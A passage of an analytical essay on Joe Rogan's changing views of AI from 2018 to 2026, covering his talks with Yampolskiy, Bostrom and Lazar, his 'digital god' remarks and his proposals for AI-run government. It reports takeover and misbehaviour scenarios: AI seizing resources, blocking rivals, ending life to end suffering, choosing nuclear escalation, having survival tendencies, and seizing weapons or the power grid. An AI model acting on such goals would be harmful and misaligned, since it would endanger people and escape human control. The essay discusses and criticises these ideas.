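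These quieter endings were very different from the film robots of 2018, and Rogan's attitude to merging human brains with AI had changed too. He had asked Musk about merging as an open question, but he now told Yampolskiy that if the human race does make it out, "My fear is that we stop being a human". He argued that biological evolution is very slow and technology is very fast, so "The only way to really survive is to integrate." Yampolskiy asked what a person could contribute to a superintelligence. Rogan said that a person could contribute nothing, but could become part of it before it had no use for them. He answered "Exactly" when Yampolskiy asked whether that was extinction with extra steps.

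This is one of Rogan's bleakest statements about AI, because he was describing the good outcome. It is also a little confused, because if the person disappears in the merger, as Rogan agreed, then that person does not survive by merging, and the argument from slow evolution gives no one a reason to merge.

Rogan still had some hope. He said he wanted a superior intelligence to be benevolent and free of the ego, greed and hunger for status that evolution had left in people. He took encouragement from an experiment in which, as he remembered it, three AIs talking among themselves began to express gratitude and switched to Sanskrit. Yampolskiy answered that an AI could be dangerous without human vices. It might gather resources or prevent rivals from appearing because those steps are useful for almost any purpose. A system trying to end suffering could also conclude that it should end life.

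### "Headed to the rocks"

Early in the conversation Rogan asked whether creating a better form of intelligence might be "the role of the human race", and whether the same thing happened throughout the cosmos. Yampolskiy replied that some people have accepted that they cannot control superintelligence and now discuss what qualities they would like their successor to have, such as a love of art and poetry. He disagreed with them, saying "I don't wanna give up yet" and that he did not care whether the killers of his family would like poems.

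Rogan took the other side, at least for the sake of argument. He said poetry matters only to people and "doesn't mean jack shit to a flower". Over half an hour later he returned to the thought, which he said he had talked about before. He said an observer from another planet would see one creature that constantly makes better things, and might take it for a caterpillar spinning a cocoon for an "electronic butterfly". In 2018 he had been vague about what humans were producing, but this time he said it was artificial life. Yampolskiy accepted that humans might not look important from far enough away, but said that bias in their favour was the last bias he was still allowed and that he meant to keep it.

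The two men had a similar disagreement about what was inevitable. Yampolskiy thinks nobody can control a superintelligence once it exists, but he does not think anybody has to build one. He was happy for people to keep using AI as a narrow tool to cure cancer or solve energy problems. Rogan did not separate the two claims. He said early on that it all "seems so inevitable", and later asked Yampolskiy whether writing his book had felt futile, since "this is happening no matter what". Rogan's view is fatalistic, but Yampolskiy's is not, because if people can choose whether to build a superintelligence, being unable to control it is a strong reason to stop.

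Near the end of the Yampolskiy episode, Rogan said he had wondered beforehand whether he would come away optimistic, and that he had not. He thought "we're in a wave that's headed to the rocks" and said, "I don't think there's much we can do about this." He sounded much less hopeful than he had at the end of the first Gladstone episode fourteen months earlier, but some of the contrast must come from the guests. The Harris brothers had told him they were growing more optimistic, while Yampolskiy had spent two hours telling him the problem was unsolvable.

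Before either interview, Rogan had doubted in 2018 that people would ever "pump the brakes", and had told Altman in 2023 that the future AI was bringing seemed inevitable. These episodes mostly show a change in his reasons for thinking so. In 2018 he pointed to people's appetite for new gadgets, which didn't explain why anyone had to build a thinking machine. In 2025 he talked about stock options, which Yampolskiy had mentioned first, and he raised the point himself that rival countries must each build AI because the other might. These are better reasons, because a race between governments can continue even when all of them would prefer to stop.

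Rogan had also lost some faith in an idea he once suggested to Musk, that "maybe companies could agree" not to switch on a dangerous machine. Yampolskiy now proposed almost the same thing. He said the leaders of the laboratories were young and rich, and could agree among themselves not to throw away forty good years. Rogan answered with what he called the counterargument, that if America does not do it, China will. Yampolskiy replied that it makes no difference who builds something nobody can control. He thought Chinese officials, many of them scientists and engineers, might slow down too if they did not feel threatened.

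Rogan asked Yampolskiy whether fear of mutual destruction could restrain countries as it had with nuclear weapons. Yampolskiy said only partly, because a person has to use a nuclear weapon, while a superintelligence would act on its own. Rogan also asked how to make the public understand faster. Protest did not appeal to him, though he had joked earlier that the people burning Waymo's driverless taxis were "directionally correct". Yampolskiy suggested a large cash prize for a working method of controlling superintelligence, reasoning that if nobody claimed it, perhaps nobody had such a method. Rogan asked how to set that up. He then told listeners to buy the book, thanked Yampolskiy for sounding the alarm, and said he "really" hoped it would help.

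## AI as god, government and the end of work: 2024 to 2026

In the same years that Rogan decided humanity was headed for disaster, he also voiced high hopes for AI. He had long used religious language about it. When he talked with Musk and Altman, he meant by a god only something too powerful to resist, but from 2024 he talked about God more literally.

### Making God

The idea of AI as a god came up in April 2024, in episode #2138, with the former Fox News host Tucker Carlson, who thought people should destroy AI if it threatened them, and again with Yampolskiy in July 2025. Rogan stated it most directly to Michael P. Masters, a biological anthropologist. "I think that's our task," he said, "to create artificial God now." According to Calfkicker's *Joe Rogan: I Think That's Our Task*, an article on a martial-arts news site, this conclusion follows from his idea of AI as humanity's successor.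 He reasons that people's appetite for better possessions "ensures technological innovation", and that an AI that can improve itself eventually becomes something like a god.

Rogan and Masters also considered whether other civilisations had seen where their technology was leading and avoided it. If that is possible, then not every curious species with free hands is bound to make a god, and humans could choose not to. Rogan admitted that humanity might be building "a prison of our own design", but he attributed this to human nature and did not treat it as a reason to stop.

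Rogan made his best-known religious remark in November 2025 on Jesse Michels's podcast, *American Alchemy*. According to Blaze Media's *Joe Rogan stuns podcast host with wild new theory about Jesus*, he praised Christianity as a faith that really "works". He pointed out that Jesus was born of a virgin and asked what could be more virgin than a computer. The Irish Times' *You don't think Jesus Christ could return as AI?* quotes him as saying that AI could return "with all the powers of Jesus". He said it would read people's minds and love them, and it would not care if they killed it, because it would go to be with God again.

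The virgin birth is a pun rather than an argument, and Rogan put part of the idea as a question. But he gave his imagined saviour the ability to read minds, which he had found "too freaky" when Musk described it in 2018. Four months before the Michels interview, he had told Yampolskiy that he was nervous about models with "survival tendencies". The AI he described to Michels had no such tendencies, so people could still switch it off.

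Michels criticised the theory during the interview, and others soon did too. The New York Times' *Could AI be the next Jesus?* called Rogan's mind "the great syncretic dorm room of American culture". The columnist Mark O'Connell discussed the remark in the Irish Times, though he was torn between thinking it too stupid to consider and suspecting that its stupidity made it significant.

O'Connell argued that Rogan was giving a more lurid version of what technologists had been saying for years. Musk had talked of a "digital God", and Kurzweil had written bestsellers predicting that human and machine intelligence would converge. Several prominent figures on Silicon Valley's right had also turned towards Christianity, and the investor Peter Thiel had just given four sold-out lectures on the Antichrist. NACBS's *Deus in Machina* likewise found Rogan "far from alone", and mentioned Patrick Gelsinger,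 former head of the chipmaker Intel.

O'Connell himself objected that an AI Jesus would belong to a large corporation, which would make it "the market made god". Rogan should have found this troubling, given his distrust of the people who own AI companies. O'Connell also wrote that AGI and superintelligence were "hardly more plausible than the second coming itself". That comparison is harder to defend now, given how quickly AI has improved since. But his point about ownership does not depend on AGI being implausible, and it matters more if the technology works.

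Rogan returned to the theme in 2026 with Bob Lazar, who says he once worked on captured alien spacecraft near Area 51, the secret military site in Nevada. In Calfkicker's *Joe Rogan on AI*, Rogan told Lazar "we're making a digital god", and Lazar agreed. Rogan then imagined giving a sentient AI unlimited computing power and letting it run for a thousand years. He said it could "harness the power of the universe itself", that perhaps this is what God is, and that "maybe we make God".

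This conflicts with what he told Michels. The AI Jesus goes back to a God who already exists, whereas in the Lazar version there may be no God until people build one. Rogan said "could" in one conversation and "maybe" in the other, so he was probably trying out ideas. In both versions, the most powerful AI might be good, a possibility he seldom acknowledged in his conversations about risk.

### President AI

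Rogan's views on AI in government have changed less. He told Altman in October 2023 that an AI president would be unbiased, talked about a "President AI" in the first Gladstone episode in May 2024, and later predicted there would be one. In July 2026 he hoped that AI could govern without corruption.

His conversation with the comedian Dave Smith suggests what prompts this. According to Rude Vulture's *I Can't Wait Till AI Takes Over Government*, they were using an AI search tool to look into reports about Cantor Fitzgerald, the former firm of the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The firm had allegedly explored buying rights to tariff refunds, which would gain value only if the courts struck down the tariffs of the president Lutnick served. An AI has no such business ties, and by 2026 Rogan was enthusiastic about letting one take over the politicians' work. A similar contempt for politicians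 had led him in 2018 to want Musk in charge of AI.

He took this furthest in September 2026, talking to the physicist Carlo Rovelli. Scribner (2026) reported in *Joe Rogan's "crazy" idea for ending all wars* that his "crazy hope" was that people would eventually "farm off" the tasks of government, including foreign relations, to AI. He said he knew the idea was terrifying, but asked listeners to think of the "disastrous effects that we've had so far with humans doing it" and to imagine that all international conflicts ended the moment AI took control of military weapons. Yet he also called AI taking over the world "horrifying".

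That concession helps to separate the threat from the remedy. When Rogan told Fridman in 2023 that AI would "manipulate world governments", he was describing something it would do without people's consent, whereas with Rovelli he described a job that people would choose to give it. That difference may not last, because a government that has handed its weapons to a more capable system may be unable to take them back, a danger Rogan had raised with Yampolskiy.

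Amy Kremer, who chairs Humans First, an organisation that wants more human control over AI, rejected the proposal. Scribner quotes her as saying that "AI is a tool, not a governing authority", and that it has no soul, conscience, moral judgment or accountability to Americans. Rogan could reply that politicians' consciences have not prevented many wars. Her objection about accountability is harder to answer, because voters can remove a corrupt president, but an AI president's decisions would depend on whoever trained it and wrote its instructions. A company could influence those decisions more than any lobbyist can influence a senator.

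His hope for peace is also circular. A country that gave its foreign policy to AI would still have enemies with armies, and if every country did so, their AIs might still have conflicting instructions. Only a single system that controlled everybody's weapons could end all wars at once, and that is hard to distinguish from the takeover he called horrifying.

### Why have jobs at all?

When Rogan talked to Altman in 2023, he worried mainly about manual jobs, and in 2024 he feared a population left without purpose. By 2026, when he talked to Evan Hafer, a founder of the Black Rifle Coffee Company, he had changed his mind about whose jobs were in danger.

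Calfkicker's *Joe Rogan Says AI Could Make Humans Obsolete* recounts the conversation. Rogan had been reading an article in which Matt Shumer compared the news from AI laboratories to the first stories about a virus in China, when hardly anyone understood what was about to happen. Rogan said that AI could now plan, build, test and fix an app within minutes, work that would have taken developers months and cost millions of dollars. Programmers were saying they no longer really had a job, because they just showed up and told the AI what to do. Hafer predicted "a white collar apocalypse" and thought paralegals and attorneys would become unnecessary because AI had instant command of case law. Rogan added that, according to Musk, medical school was already a waste of time because Tesla's Optimus robots would treat people at home better than any doctor could.

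Calfkicker describes Shumer as someone leaving an AI company, but he was running one. That was a reason for caution, since a man who sells AI products gains when people think AI is astonishing. Rogan considered what cheerful investors stood to gain, but he does not seem to have done the same with an alarming article. Rogan was right about the programmers, though, and his description shows that a job can change completely before it disappears, since somebody still had to tell the machine what to build.

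Rogan expected a change as big as "the invention of the internet times a million", and said the real question was how people would adjust. Hafer suggested that the economy might split in two, with human-made goods labeled the way organic food is. This would preserve some jobs, but only for people whose customers care who made a product and can afford to pay more for it.

Rogan was gloomier. Asked where it might all lead, he said, "We're obsolete." He then imagined a program designed to eliminate all the world's problems. He said it would trace them to natural disasters and humans, and that humans cause most of them. In earlier years, the hostile machines he imagined usually despised people. This program would be dangerous even without feelings about people, because it would follow its instruction too literally, which is closer to what Yampolskiy and the Harris brothers had warned him about.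 The scenario also raises a problem for his hopes for AI in government, because a system told to end all war could reason in the same way.

Musk's answer to the loss of work is "universal high income". He predicts that AI and robots will produce so much that everyone can live well without a job. This would also require the owners of the robots to share what the robots made, voluntarily or through taxes. Musk would be one of those owners, so his promise is the kind of reassurance Rogan usually doubts.

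### Bostrom returns

In 2024, Rogan was afraid of what people would do without work. When Bostrom came back in July 2026 for episode #2525, Rogan instead asked why people must have jobs at all.

Bostrom was a good person to ask, since his 2024 book *Deep Utopia* is about what would be left for people to do if AI went well. Losing paid work is the easier part of the problem, because people could still exercise, cook and bring up children. But if a pill could keep them fit and a machine could raise children better than any parent, many of the reasons for doing those things would weaken too. People might then have to set themselves artificial goals, as they do in games. Rogan's question is about the easier part. Many retired people are happy without jobs, but they have pensions, and most still have someone who needs them.

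The conversation also covered merging with AI, which Rogan had described to Yampolskiy a year earlier as the only way to survive, and a comparison with a whitewater raft. The comparison can be read as fatalistic or optimistic, since people on a raft cannot stop the river but can still steer. The wave Rogan had described to Yampolskiy did not allow for steering.

Rogan said he wished for an AI optimist with no financial stake in the technology. Such people may be scarce, because those who expect AI to go well and know how to build it have good reasons to work in the industry. But the wish suggests that he still wanted someone to persuade him.

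He also recalled that AI had not loomed over civilisation six years earlier. This is a fair description of the public mood but a less accurate one of Rogan himself, who was already frightened of AI in 2018.

### Three positions in one episode

Calfkicker's *Joe Rogan Keeps Sharing Contradictory Takes On AI* accuses Rogan of holding three "mutually exclusive positions" in the Lazar episode. He said the engineers working on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, think it is already sentient. When Lazar said AI was going to kill everyone, Rogan disagreed and said it would "prevent us from breeding" and let people die off. Later, after a discussion of Iran and nuclear weapons, he proposed AI as a government.

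The first of these was not clearly Rogan's position, because he was reporting what he believed engineers thought. Anthropic itself says it does not know whether Claude has experiences. A sentient AI could also be dangerous, as humans have been. Rogan's reply to Lazar is consistent too, because he was distinguishing between an AI that attacks people and one that leaves them childless. He had made a similar distinction when he talked to Yampolskiy about chatbot companions. Lazar answered that this would kill people as well. Universal childlessness would end the species, but it would not kill anyone alive at the time.

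The proposal for an AI government is harder to defend. Rogan was recommending rule by AI, not just expecting it and hoping it would go well, and a ruler that lets its subjects die out is a poor choice. According to Calfkicker's other article on the episode, Rogan told Lazar that AI chooses a nuclear response in about 98% of simulated war games, because its goal is to win and maximum force may be the fastest way. That claim conflicts even more sharply with his proposal, because if he believed it, he had a strong reason not to put AI in charge of a nuclear power. He still made his suggestion about military weapons to Rovelli later that year.

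Rogan can consistently think that AI is inevitable, dangerous and possibly better than humans, but he uses "better" in at least two ways. When he calls AI humanity's successor, he means that it might be a superior form of life, which could be true even if it replaced everyone. He also wants it to end wars and corruption, which would be better for people only if they survived.

Rogan's view that AI is inevitable raises a different problem. If nobody can affect what is coming, there is little point in proposing an AI government or in being appalled, as he was in 2025, at a plan to block states from regulating AI. His reactions make more sense if he thinks AI is inevitable but its uses are not, a distinction he has rarely made. Calfkicker's complaint that he is "reacting, riffing, and moving on" is therefore fair, even though most of its examples are not contradictions. He seldom says how likely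 he thinks any of these futures is, so a hope he mentions in passing can sound as firm as a fear he has had for years.

By the end of September 2026, within two weeks of the report on his hopes for world peace, Rogan sounded frightened again. *Controversial Podcaster Joe Rogan Issues Terrifying Warning About Future of AI* (West, 2026) quotes him telling the comedian Sam Morril that AI was *1984*, *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* "on steroids". "I think we're in trouble," he said. His references were still mostly films, but he also mentioned current news of AI breaking into websites. He said people thought the problem was manageable because AI was only doing that, and asked what would happen when it took over the power grid.

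West's article also describes a warning from Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic and quit Anthropic because he thought the companies were "gambling with our lives". Coxon said the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His account supports Rogan's doubt, in 2025, that AI's builders believed their own reassurances. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies agreed on shared safety standards. West reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google had since slowed their operations. Rogan had suggested an agreement of this kind to Musk eight years earlier.
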